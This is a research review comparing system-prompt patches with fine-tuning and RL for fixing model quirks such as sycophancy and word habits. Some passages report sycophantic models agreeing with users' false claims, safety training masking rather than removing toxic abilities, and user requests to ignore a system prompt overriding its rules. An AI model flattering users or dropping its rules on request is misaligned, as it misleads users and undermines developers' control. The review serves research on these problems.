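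*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar division by treating a prompt as evidence. In this account, a trained model behaves like a Bayesian predictor that has learned which kinds of text are common and updates its expectations as it processes the prompt. Suppose a model initially gives a chatty reply a probability of 0.6 and a terse reply 0.4, and an instruction is nine times as likely to precede a terse reply as a chatty one. The instruction then raises the probability of a terse reply to 3.6/4.2, or about 86%. Genewein and colleagues also found that prompting has some fundamental limits that a developer can overcome only by changing the weights.

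### How much a prompt can do in principle

Other theorems make prompts look far more powerful. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They designed this transformer to work as an interpreter. The prompt contains a program of very simple commands, such as "move left" and "write 1", which the transformer carries out while writing down its intermediate steps. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

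This does not contradict Petrov and colleagues, because the transformer's weights already contained the ability to run programs. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class when given a suitable soft prompt. They also proved that no prompt of any length can make a given single-layer transformer memorise certain datasets.

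Many of the positive results depend on weights that researchers chose by hand and that training might never produce. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) avoids this problem by using random weights. It proves that a one-layer transformer with random weights can almost surely approximate any function in a broad class of fairly smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt acts as a stored example, and the output is an average of the stored answers, weighted by attention towards the examples closest to the user's input. The user's input here is a single token, so there is no ratio of attention among the user's tokens for the prompt to change.

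The method needs very long prompts when the inputs vary in many dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2a/(2a + d)), where n is the length of the prompt, a measures the smoothness of the function, and d is the number of dimensions. With a = 1 and d = 10, this is n^(−1/6), so halving the bound requires a prompt 64 times as long.

Developers write system prompts in words, which gives them fewer options than a soft prompt would. Petrov and colleagues illustrated the difference with a vocabulary of V tokens. A one-token instruction can select at most V behaviours, but there are V^V ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token message. If V is 3, the instruction can select at most 3 of the 27 possible behaviours. A single soft-prompt vector could select any of the 27 in a transformer designed for the purpose.

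*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to prompts of many words. No transformer with fixed weights can solve every task through prompts of reasonable length. If a model fails at a task that requires long answers, a short prompt will probably not fix the failure. A very long prompt can dominate the output, so the model probably gives the same answer to all questions that share the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

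Their results on testing apply more directly to prompt patches. If a developer chooses a prompt because it works on a set of examples, it will reliably work on new ones only if the set has, roughly, more examples than the prompt has tokens. A developer who adjusts a 60-token instruction until ten test conversations come out right has therefore learned little about how it will perform in the next thousand. The other limits matter less here because they concern difficult or arbitrary tasks, and leaving out "Certainly" is easy.

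### An instruction as a temporary change to the weights

A prompt leaves the weights alone, but it is possible to calculate a change to the weights that would have had the same effect. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a formula for it. Let a be the output of the attention layer at some token without the instruction, and let a + δ be the output with it. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. To replace the instruction, we need a change ΔW for which (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). The smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

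ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The formula works because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly Wδ. Since ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, it has rank one and can move the output only along the direction of Wδ.

A two-dimensional example shows the calculation. Let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let a = (1, 1). Suppose the instruction moves the attention output to (1, 3), so δ = (0, 2). Then:

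- Wδ = (0, 4) and ‖a‖² = 2.
- ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2).
- W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 4).
- Multiplying this new matrix by (1, 1) gives (1, 6).
- Multiplying the original W by (1, 3) also gives (1, 6).

Now suppose that at the next token the attention output is (1, −1) without the instruction and (2, −1) with it. The same calculation gives a ΔW with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0), so the same instruction is now equivalent to a different weight change. Because the two attention outputs are at right angles, adding the two changes gives a single fixed matrix that reproduces the effect at both tokens. But a matrix acting on d-dimensional vectors is fully determined once it matches the effect on d independent attention outputs, and a real conversation can contain many more than d kinds of token.

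Dherin and colleagues looked for the best compromise by calculating the exact change for each of up to 100 sample inputs and fitting one fixed matrix to all of them. They tested this in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. With many samples, the fitted matrix was about as accurate on new inputs as on the samples. The test provides little evidence about whether one fixed matrix could replace an English instruction in a large model.

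A hidden instruction leaves the stored weights W unchanged. ΔW describes the instruction's effect as an equivalent change to W, so if the developer deletes the instruction, δ becomes zero and so does ΔW. Fine-tuning overwrites W or adds a stored matrix to it, and the change remains for every later conversation.

The formula is exact. In a ten-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues found that the layers' outputs with the context matched their outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million. Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, and the full version of the formula accounts for this with an extra vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result, again with a rank-one change, and leaves analyzing models trained on language to future work.

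The formula is not evidence that an instruction works like fine-tuning, because it holds for any text, including nonsense, and even for a model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues found that the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning, but their prompts contained worked examples of the same regression problem that they used for the fine-tuning. A sentence that forbids goblins contains no examples of good replies, so the result may not apply to it.

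### What a training step does

Fine-tuning changes the stored weights in many small steps. Each step follows the rule

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

L is the loss, which for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the sum of −log probabilities from the first section. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The rule moves every weight in the direction that makes the example replies more probable.

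Each good example has less effect as the quirk becomes rarer. Suppose a model has one adjustable number z and opens with "Certainly" with probability p = e^z/(1 + e^z), which starts at 25%. The training example opens plainly, so the loss is −log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to z is p. With a learning rate of η = 1, one step lowers z by 0.25, and p falls from 25% to 20.6%. Once p has reached 2%, another step lowers z by only 0.02, and p falls to 1.96%. Good examples alone therefore reduce the habit more and more slowly, and never bring it to exactly zero.

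In a real model, z is a score that depends on many weights, rather than a weight itself. Each of those weights also affects other outputs, so changing them to correct a quirk can cause side effects.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves a remainder

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly maximise an objective of this form:

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the average of log(P_new/P_original) over replies that the new model writes. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Without this penalty, training can push a model towards strange replies that happen to score well.

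If training could find the best possible solution, the result would be

P_new(y) = P_original(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for a reply y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal new model is therefore the original model with its replies reweighted.

Suppose the original model opens with "Certainly" 25% of the time. A developer gives those replies a reward of −1 and all others a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a "Certainly" reply by e^(−2), or about 0.135, and their share falls to 4.3%. With β = 0.25, it falls to 0.6%. No finite penalty reduces it to zero. The same formula describes how a quirk can arise. With β = 0.5, a reward of +1 for mentioning goblins would multiply the odds of a reply that mentions them by about 7.4.

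Replies with equal rewards keep their original ratio. If the reward punishes only "Certainly", and the original model wrote "Sure" twice as often as "Absolutely", the trained model will too, and both will become more common. Askell's reason for listing synonyms in the prompt therefore also applies to rewards. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, so these figures show a tendency and don't predict the result of a particular run.

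### How much of the model LoRA trains

LoRA applies the same kinds of training to only the small addition BA. The number of trainable values is proportional to the rank (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023), so raising the rank from 8, as in the first section's example, to 16 doubles the number to 131,072, which is 0.78% of the entries in the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it reduced the number of trainable values in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000. On four models of different sizes, including GPT-3, the quality was about as good as with full fine-tuning or better.

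A LoRA addition, BA, and the ΔW that stands in for an instruction both have low rank. But BA is the same for every token in every conversation, while the ΔW changes from token to token and exists only while the instruction is present. The number of trainable values is a poor guide to what a method can do. In the counting experiment by Petrov and colleagues, a rank-one LoRA learned a task that a prefix with the same number of trainable values could not.

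### What researchers find in fine-tuned models

Two different changes inside a network can have the same effect on its replies. For example, a component might raise the score of the word "goblin" whenever some internal signal is above 1, and playful questions might produce a signal of 1.2. Training could weaken the component, or it could leave the component unchanged and lower the signal to 0.9, so that the component no longer switches on. In both cases, the model stops using the word. But if training has only lowered the signal, an unusual request that adds 0.3 will bring it back to 1.2, and the model will start using the word again.

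*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) bypassed its ability to produce toxic text without removing that ability. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the other.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk, Lubana and co-authors, 2023) examined what fine-tuning changes inside a model, using synthetic tasks because they make it easier to tell what a model has learned. The paper found that fine-tuning rarely changed the model's underlying abilities. Instead, it usually added a minimal transformation on top of them, called a "wrapper", which made the abilities themselves appear to have changed. Further training on a task where a hidden ability was useful brought the ability back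 after only a few gradient steps. A model that had really lost the ability should have needed longer to relearn it.

Fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even when the model processes text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights and had been trained to hold false beliefs, give bad advice, love cats, or hide a secret word.

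The researchers ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences for each position and translated the results into related words. These words often reflected the fine-tuning. For the model trained to love cats, whose training data consisted only of numbers, the ten most probable words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations, its replies to ordinary requests also began to resemble the training material.

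An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of each model's training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A model can therefore seem normal in conversation while its activations reveal how a developer changed it.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by shifting towards cakes all the time, without learning when cakes are relevant. When the researchers removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the intended lesson less effective. A developer who corrects "Certainly" with thousands of examples that are all short and blunt might create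 a similar shift towards bluntness. Including other kinds of replies could reduce that risk.

This evidence concerns models rather different from those that produced the quirks in the previous section. Minder and colleagues studied models that had acquired a behaviour rather than lost one, and they warn that such narrow training may be a poor guide to the broader training of chatbots. Jain and colleagues used synthetic tasks, which are even further from a commercial product. OpenAI's account of the goblins covers word counts and reward scores but does not compare the models' activations before and after a correction.

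### Whether training removes a quirk

A prompt patch hides a quirk without changing the weights behind it. Training goes further, because the new behaviour no longer depends on a piece of text. But the studies of toxicity and synthetic tasks found old abilities still present after training, and the ideal solution in reinforcement learning only makes unwanted replies less likely. Petrov and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model misbehave. If prompts mostly bring out skills that a model already has, then a prompt that elicits forbidden content suggests that safety training masked the skill rather than removing it.

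For most quirks, a developer would not want to remove the ability. The model should still be able to write "Certainly, madam" for a butler or describe a goblin in a fantasy story, but it should do so less often when nobody has asked. Training can change that default, and the fact that the model still knows the word is not evidence that the correction failed. It would be better evidence if the old rate returned in ordinary conversations that the training data had not covered, such as those in another language.

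To find out whether a quirk is hidden or gone, a tester needs a third model for comparison, one that never had the quirk. Based on the theory and the studies above, we would expect the following results.

| Test | Model with a prompt patch | Model trained to suppress the quirk | Model that never had the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the instruction | Old rate returns | No instruction to delete | No instruction to delete |
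| Try ordinary conversations unlike those in the correction data | Rate depends on how well the instruction applies | Rate may rise | Rate stays low |
| Train briefly on examples of the quirk | Habit is already in the weights | Rate probably rises quickly | Rate rises more slowly |

The last column is needed because any language model can learn to overuse "goblin" given enough examples. Fast relearning suggests a hidden habit only if the comparison model learns more slowly.

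Developers can sometimes get a model of this third kind without suppressing anything. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored weights from before the faulty update. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the creature words out of its data to prevent later models from learning the habit. That is a stronger remedy than training a finished model to avoid the word, provided the developer has found the real cause and the later model does not start from weights that already contain the habit.

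## Experiments that compare instructions with fine-tuning directly

To find out whether fine-tuning or hidden instructions will correct more replies, someone has to apply both to the same model and score them on the same test, because knowing what each changes inside the model is not enough. The experiments most similar to correcting a real quirk involve correcting a classifier's errors, inserting or removing a chosen topic in a chatbot's replies, reducing sycophancy, or raising scores on difficult tasks.

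### Written patches for a classifier

Murty and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons in 2022, with the model of restaurant reviews from the first section. It was a version of Google's T5-large. Each patch had the form "if c, then q", where c is a condition and q is what follows from it. One trained part of the system, the gating head, estimated the probability g(x, c) that the condition held for a review x. Another, the interpreter head, made a new prediction I(x, q) from the review and the consequence. If f(x) is the original prediction, the patched one is

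Fix(x) = g(x, c) × I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) × f(x)

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% chance of being positive. If the gate is 0.9 and the interpreter's estimate is 95%, the patched prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 89%. For a sentence about police finding a bomb, the gate might be 0.05, and a prediction of 30% would rise only to 33%. When a developer had written several patches, the system used the one with the highest gate value.

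T5 could not do this without further training. Before deployment, the researchers trained both heads on artificial reviews and patches generated from templates. Many contained invented words such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meanings changed from one example to the next, so the model could get their meanings only from the patch. When the researchers left these words out of the training, accuracy on tests that depended on the patch fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

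The trained system scored 100% on both the relevant and the irrelevant cases in the controlled sentiment tests, and the plain prompt from the first section did far worse on both. On real reviews with slang such as "bomb" and "dope", the patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%, while the same patches used as a plain prompt lowered it to 85.2%. In a control test with the words used in their ordinary senses, the original model made no mistakes, but the prompted model got only 70.1% right. The patches worked because the researchers had taught the model to use them, much as developers now train chatbots to follow instructions.

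The researchers compared the patches with fine-tuning by training the original model on between 2 and 128 labelled examples, repeating each run with five random seeds. On reviews that mentioned star ratings, fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples to match the patches. It also needed more than 100 in a second task, deciding from a text whether two people were married, where seven patches had raised the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) from 65.5 to 72.9. On the slang reviews, 16 examples were enough, but accuracy on the control test dropped sharply with more training because the model had learned to treat "bomb" as praise in every case.

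The figure of 100 examples somewhat overstates the advantage of patches. It leaves out the artificial data used to teach the model to use patches, although the developer has to do that training only once. It also leaves out the work of reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors to decide what to write in the patches.

The marriage task also shows that testing patches one at a time can be misleading. Six of the seven patches, used alone, scored below the unpatched model because the gate often applied them to the wrong texts. The patches worked when combined because the gate usually gave a suitable patch a higher value than an unsuitable one.

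### Inserting a concept: AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. It also tested steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it writes. The goal was to make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests.

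The benchmark has four sets of 500 concepts, two sets for each model. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it. The researchers used these for full supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for LoRA, and for LoReFT, which trains a small correction to the activations instead of the weights. For the prompt, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction, and the researchers put it in front of each request. A judge model then gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, answering the request, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

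score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply that gets 2, 1 and 2 points on the three ratings has an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A model therefore can't earn a good score just by repeating the name of a bridge.

Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894, followed by LoReFT at 0.741, SFT at 0.676 and LoRA at 0.615, though SFT was tested only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts. The best steering method scored 0.543. Almost all of prompting's lead came from the larger model. On the 2-billion model, prompting and LoReFT were nearly tied, with prompting scoring 0.698 and 0.731 on the two sets and LoReFT scoring 0.701 and 0.722. On the 9-billion model, prompting scored about 1.07 on both sets, while LoReFT scored 0.777 and 0.764. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so the same kind of prompt has more effect on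 them.

AxBench omits much of what a developer needs to know when choosing a fix for a quirk. The target concept is supposed to appear in every reply, so there are no irrelevant cases on which to measure an invariance rate. The concepts are also unlike most quirks. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) sorted 500 of them and found that 20% concerned programming and the web, and none was a form of output. Quirks such as opening with "Certainly" and writing too much are habits of form. The main test also involves adding a behavior the model would not normally show, whereas a developer correcting a quirk wants to remove one.

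### Better training narrows the gap

Later researchers kept the benchmark and improved the training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, gave the model pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without, and trained it to prefer one or the other, depending on the sign of a control number. They also tested two larger models from the Gemma 3 family. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained small additions to the activations in every layer to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt causes. The table gives these later scores beside the original ones. The Gemma 2 scores are for the sets of concepts drawn from layer 20.

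| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| LoRA, original training | 0.641 | 0.602 | n/a | n/a |
| LoRA, trained on pairs | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Single steering vector, trained on pairs | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Trained imitation of the prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 | n/a | n/a |

The Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts and allowed longer replies, so scores can be compared within a column but not between columns. On the smallest model, two of the trained methods beat the prompt, but the trained imitation's higher score came with a noticeable drop in how well the replies answered the request. From 9 billion weights upwards, only the trained imitation beat the prompt, and by a small margin.

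LoRA's low scores may be due as much to the training recipe as to the method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports 0.914 for LoRA on the 2-billion-parameter model, with the setting for each concept chosen by its results on the other 499. This score comes from a separate experiment, so it doesn't prove that LoRA beats prompting on that model. But LoRA has now scored 0.641, 0.793 and 0.914 on much the same task, a wider range than the gap between prompting and fine-tuning in the original study, so a single poor result is weak evidence against fine-tuning.

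Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) raise another objection in *Steering LLMs?*, that the prompt baseline can seem unfair because the developer had already trained the model to follow prompts. This matters for comparing steering methods in the abstract, but a developer choosing a fix already has the trained model and may as well use that training. Their doubts about the judge are more serious, because they found replies that plainly contained the concept but scored zero for it. In a small trial, Danish students gave some higher scores than the judge did, but the results showed no clear bias towards one method.

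Heyman and Vandeputte also looked at why simple steering works less well than a prompt. They told Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to be sycophantic, and measured how far the instruction moved the activations at each token of the reply. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. The attention formula in the previous section allows for this variation, but most steering methods add the same vector at every token. Letting the strength vary between tokens improved single-layer steering on all three models that Heyman and Vandeputte tested for personality traits.

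### Removing a concept

Wu, Yu and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to correcting a quirk. They rewrote the requests to draw out the concept, then tried to keep it out of the replies, using either a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept or a steering vector from the earlier training, applied in reverse. The judge scored the absence of the concept instead of its presence.

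Prompting scored higher than the best vector on all six sets of concepts. Its scores ranged from 1.258 to 1.447, compared with 0.862 to 1.211 for the best vectors. This is good evidence that models of this size can obey an instruction to leave something out.

The study provides less evidence about fine-tuning, because the researchers did not test LoRA or LoReFT for removing concepts. The unwanted concept also came from the user's request, while a mention of goblins in a coding session comes from the model's weights. A closer experiment would train a quirk into a model, then remove it from one copy with an instruction and from another with further training.

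The ranking reversed when the user told the model to ignore the instruction. The researchers tested this by writing such requests for 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts. The prompt scored 0.427 and the vector 0.870 on the 12-billion model, while the prompt scored 0.275 and the vector 0.734 on the 27-billion model. Wu, Yu and colleagues noticed that these requests overrode the system prompt more easily in models that were better at following instructions. This is a serious weakness for a safety rule, but it matters less for a quirk such as saying "Certainly", which few users will try to restore.

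### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a better test case than an inserted quirk about a bridge, because models acquire it in ordinary training. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied Google's PaLM models with up to 540 billion weights. They found that sycophancy increased with model size and with training to follow instructions. The models would agree with a false sum if the user did, even though they correctly rejected it when the user gave no opinion. The researchers fine-tuned the models on artificial examples, built from public language tasks, that encouraged them to disregard the user's opinion. This training only had to make the models give answers they could already produce.

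An instruction can draw on the same knowledge by giving examples instead of a rule. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test in which three or eight worked examples preceded each question. In these examples, a user suggested a wrong answer and the model replied with the right one. This reduced sycophancy by an average of 13.4 percentage points, more than any other existing method in the study. The researchers concluded that examples in the prompt can partially override the sycophantic tendency.

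A trained fix can depend on the prompt too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) compares four ways of training against sycophancy, each under two prompts. Pinpoint tuning, which changes only 32 attention heads, did very well under the prompt used in its training, with a final sycophancy score of 0.03. Under the other prompt, the model's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on plain questions and by 12 when the user had stated a view. Training on synthetic data improved the model under both prompts, and so did a form of reinforcement learning (RL) that needs no labelled answers.

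Pinpoint tuning used only one prompt during training, so the training did not require the new behaviour to hold under others. The study attributes the weakness under other prompts to tuning so few heads with a single instruction format. Developers often rewrite their system prompts, as Anthropic's record shows, so a correction trained under one prompt needs to be tested under each new one.

Training can also make a quirk worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks sycophantic agreement through the training of OLMo 3, an open model with public training data and intermediate versions. The rate more than doubled during direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training on pairs of replies described in the previous section, and stayed high through the RL that followed.

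The researchers then repeated the DPO stage separately with each of its two kinds of data. Pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. The other kind, delta learning data, produced even more sycophancy than the full mixture. The researchers also trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of teacher models. The more sycophantic the preferred teacher was compared with the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became, even though the data was neutral. A developer who fine-tunes a model to correct one habit can pass on another this way, and reading the examples may not reveal it.

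Sycophancy studies also differ in what they count as success. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) asked the model each training question twice, once plainly and once with a user who preferred a wrong answer, and used its reply to the plain version as the training target for both. The comparison was fine-tuning on replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for an earlier study, which might teach a newer model outdated standards and weaker reasoning. The study tested for sycophancy by inserting wrong suggestions into MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and used the unchanged questions to check whether the model had become worse at answering.

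Even this pair of tests would miss a model that now refuses to change its answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a correction should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers, a concern similar to Askell's warning about a model that insists on its errors. To check for this, a tester needs conversations in which the user is right and the model should change its answer.

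The sycophancy results come from different models and tests, so the 13.4 points for worked examples can't be compared with the 0.03 for pinpoint tuning. They do show that both kinds of fix can reduce sycophancy, and that a trained fix may fail under an unfamiliar prompt.

### Automatic prompt rewriting against reinforcement learning

In most of these studies, a person or a model wrote the instruction once, while the trained methods went through many rounds of adjustment. *GEPA* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by improving the prompt automatically. The system runs a model on some tasks and records its actions, including its reasoning and tool use. A language model reads these records, describes what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt, which the system then tests. The system keeps a set of prompts with different strengths, excluding any that another prompt beats on every task, and combines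 lessons from them.

The experiment compared GEPA, a prompt optimiser, with GRPO, a form of RL that samples several replies to each task and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. GEPA learned much faster and ended with a substantially higher score. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

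The speed plausibly comes from using written diagnoses, which can identify the step that failed so that the next prompt can include a warning about it. GRPO reduces each attempt to a score, and a low score doesn't show which step failed.

GEPA measures skill at tasks, though, so its results don't carry over directly to quirks. Unlike a wrong answer to a competition problem, a mention of goblins is sometimes appropriate. If the system scored prompts only by how few goblins appeared, it could choose one that banned fantasy altogether. The score would also have to include conversations that the prompt shouldn't affect, and the result by Yu and colleagues implies that longer prompts would need more of them.

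### When each fix has the advantage

Whether instructions can correct a quirk depends largely on whether the model can already do the right thing. PaLM could recognize that the sums were false, and GPT-5.5 could write about code without goblins, so a fix only had to change the default. If the skill is missing, as in the counting experiment by Petrov and colleagues, the developer has to train the model. For instructions to work, the model must also be good at following them, which T5 was not.

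A prompt patch also works only if somebody can put the fault into words. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced AxBench's machine-written descriptions with simple tags people had given their own forum posts, such as "baseball", and prompting scored clearly better. They suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested how well models follow formatting rules. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed 85.7% of them when the prompt contained the rule, and at most 71.9% when trained changes were applied to its activations instead. Part of that gap comes from rules that contain a number, such as "Include two sections", because a single trained change cannot specify the number. When those rules were excluded, the best trained method beat prompting on three of four models.

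A specific word, such as "Certainly", is easy to identify in an instruction. Sycophancy is harder to describe, because a rule against flattery doesn't specify when praise is deserved. Worked examples in the prompt can convey some of what the rule leaves out, and a large set of training examples can convey more.

Fine-tuning therefore needs good data most of all. An instruction is usually the better choice when there are few or no examples. With a hundred or more, fine-tuning caught up with instructions in two of the three tests by Murty and colleagues, and on the smallest Gemma model it did better with only 72 pairs. The examples must also show where the correction doesn't apply, or the model may apply it too widely. Sixteen slang reviews taught T5 that "bomb" means good, and a few hundred replies without goblins might teach a model to avoid goblins even in a fairy tale.

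A developer can combine a prompt with training. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a trained change in a single layer, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's score on the formatting rules rose from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1%. The other three models gained more, between 16 and 24 percentage points, but their replies became less coherent.

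## How long each fix lasts

Most experiments in the previous section scored a model's reply to a single request. A deployed fix also has to work in the fortieth reply of a conversation, under a prompt with dozens of other instructions, and after the developer releases a new model. A fix that works in one of these conditions can fail in another.

### Over a long conversation

Even a fix that never weakens will probably fail somewhere in a long conversation. Suppose each reply has a 98% chance of being free of the quirk, and the replies are independent. The chance of 50 clean replies is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one slip is 64%. The calculation is the same for an instruction and for fine-tuning. A developer would need a fix that works in 99.9% of replies to have a 95% chance of 50 clean ones. Seeing the quirk in the fortieth reply is therefore poor evidence that a fix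 has worn off. A tester has to compare how often the quirk appears in late replies with how often it appears in early ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how well chatbots keep following their instructions by letting two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and even began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

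Li and colleagues suspected that the drift happens because later text takes attention away from the system prompt. In 12 conversations, they tracked how much attention one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the prompt. The prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it fall with every new token. They explained this mathematically by arguing that the model's own tokens stay close to the directions that the prompt's vectors already occupy, while a user's words add new directions. They called the link between attention and drift a hypothesis because they had shown only that the two occur together.

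They also tried to restore the lost attention. Their method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. When both methods lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by the same amount, split-softmax preserved the instruction at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better late in the conversation. But Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, got little improvement from split-softmax in their tests. That weakens the attention explanation somewhat, though they used other models and mostly shorter conversations.

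Newer models drift as well. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, with rules taken from real users, such as "Don't use any pronouns". When the user gave one rule at the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% from the first turn to the last. With three rules at the start it fell by 38%, and when the user added the rules one at a time it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule. The study did not include the most capable commercial models, and the rules appeared in the user's messages instead of a system prompt.

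These rules do resemble prompt patches in one respect, because each had to work against a model's default behavior. The researchers ensured this by discarding any rule that models usually followed without being told. For a prompt patch, the default is the quirk. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which models stopped following such rules as the conversation went on and returned to their default way of replying.

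Repeating the rule seems to help. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which compliance fell from 81% to 64% over 20 turns. Repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. In the tests by Canaverde and colleagues, replacing the old rule with a new one restored accuracy to its first-turn level, but accuracy then fell faster than before. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) examines models that can restate a constraint when asked and still break it, so the problem is not always that the model has lost the rule.

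Drift can level off before an instruction loses all effect. In *Drift No More?* (2025), a model had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. According to *Models Recall What They Violate*, the model's behaviour settled at a stable level instead of getting steadily worse. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, found that models kept to early instructions at least as well in longer tasks as in shorter ones. But the testers had supplied earlier replies that obeyed the instructions, which gave the models examples to imitate. In a real conversation, a reply that mentions a goblin also stays in the text, and the model may imitate that too. Real replies are therefore not independent, although the 64% calculation assumed they were.

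There is less evidence on whether fine-tuning lasts better. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained method that steers the model towards a chosen concept at every token, so its effect does not depend on a sentence at the start of the conversation. The effect still weakened when the training examples contained only single exchanges. Over turns 2 to 10, the method scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone, and by the tenth turn its score was down to 0.75. A version also trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. A LoRA variant with the same long-context training, which needs a line of text to specify the concept, scored only 0.12 by the tenth turn when that line appeared just once.

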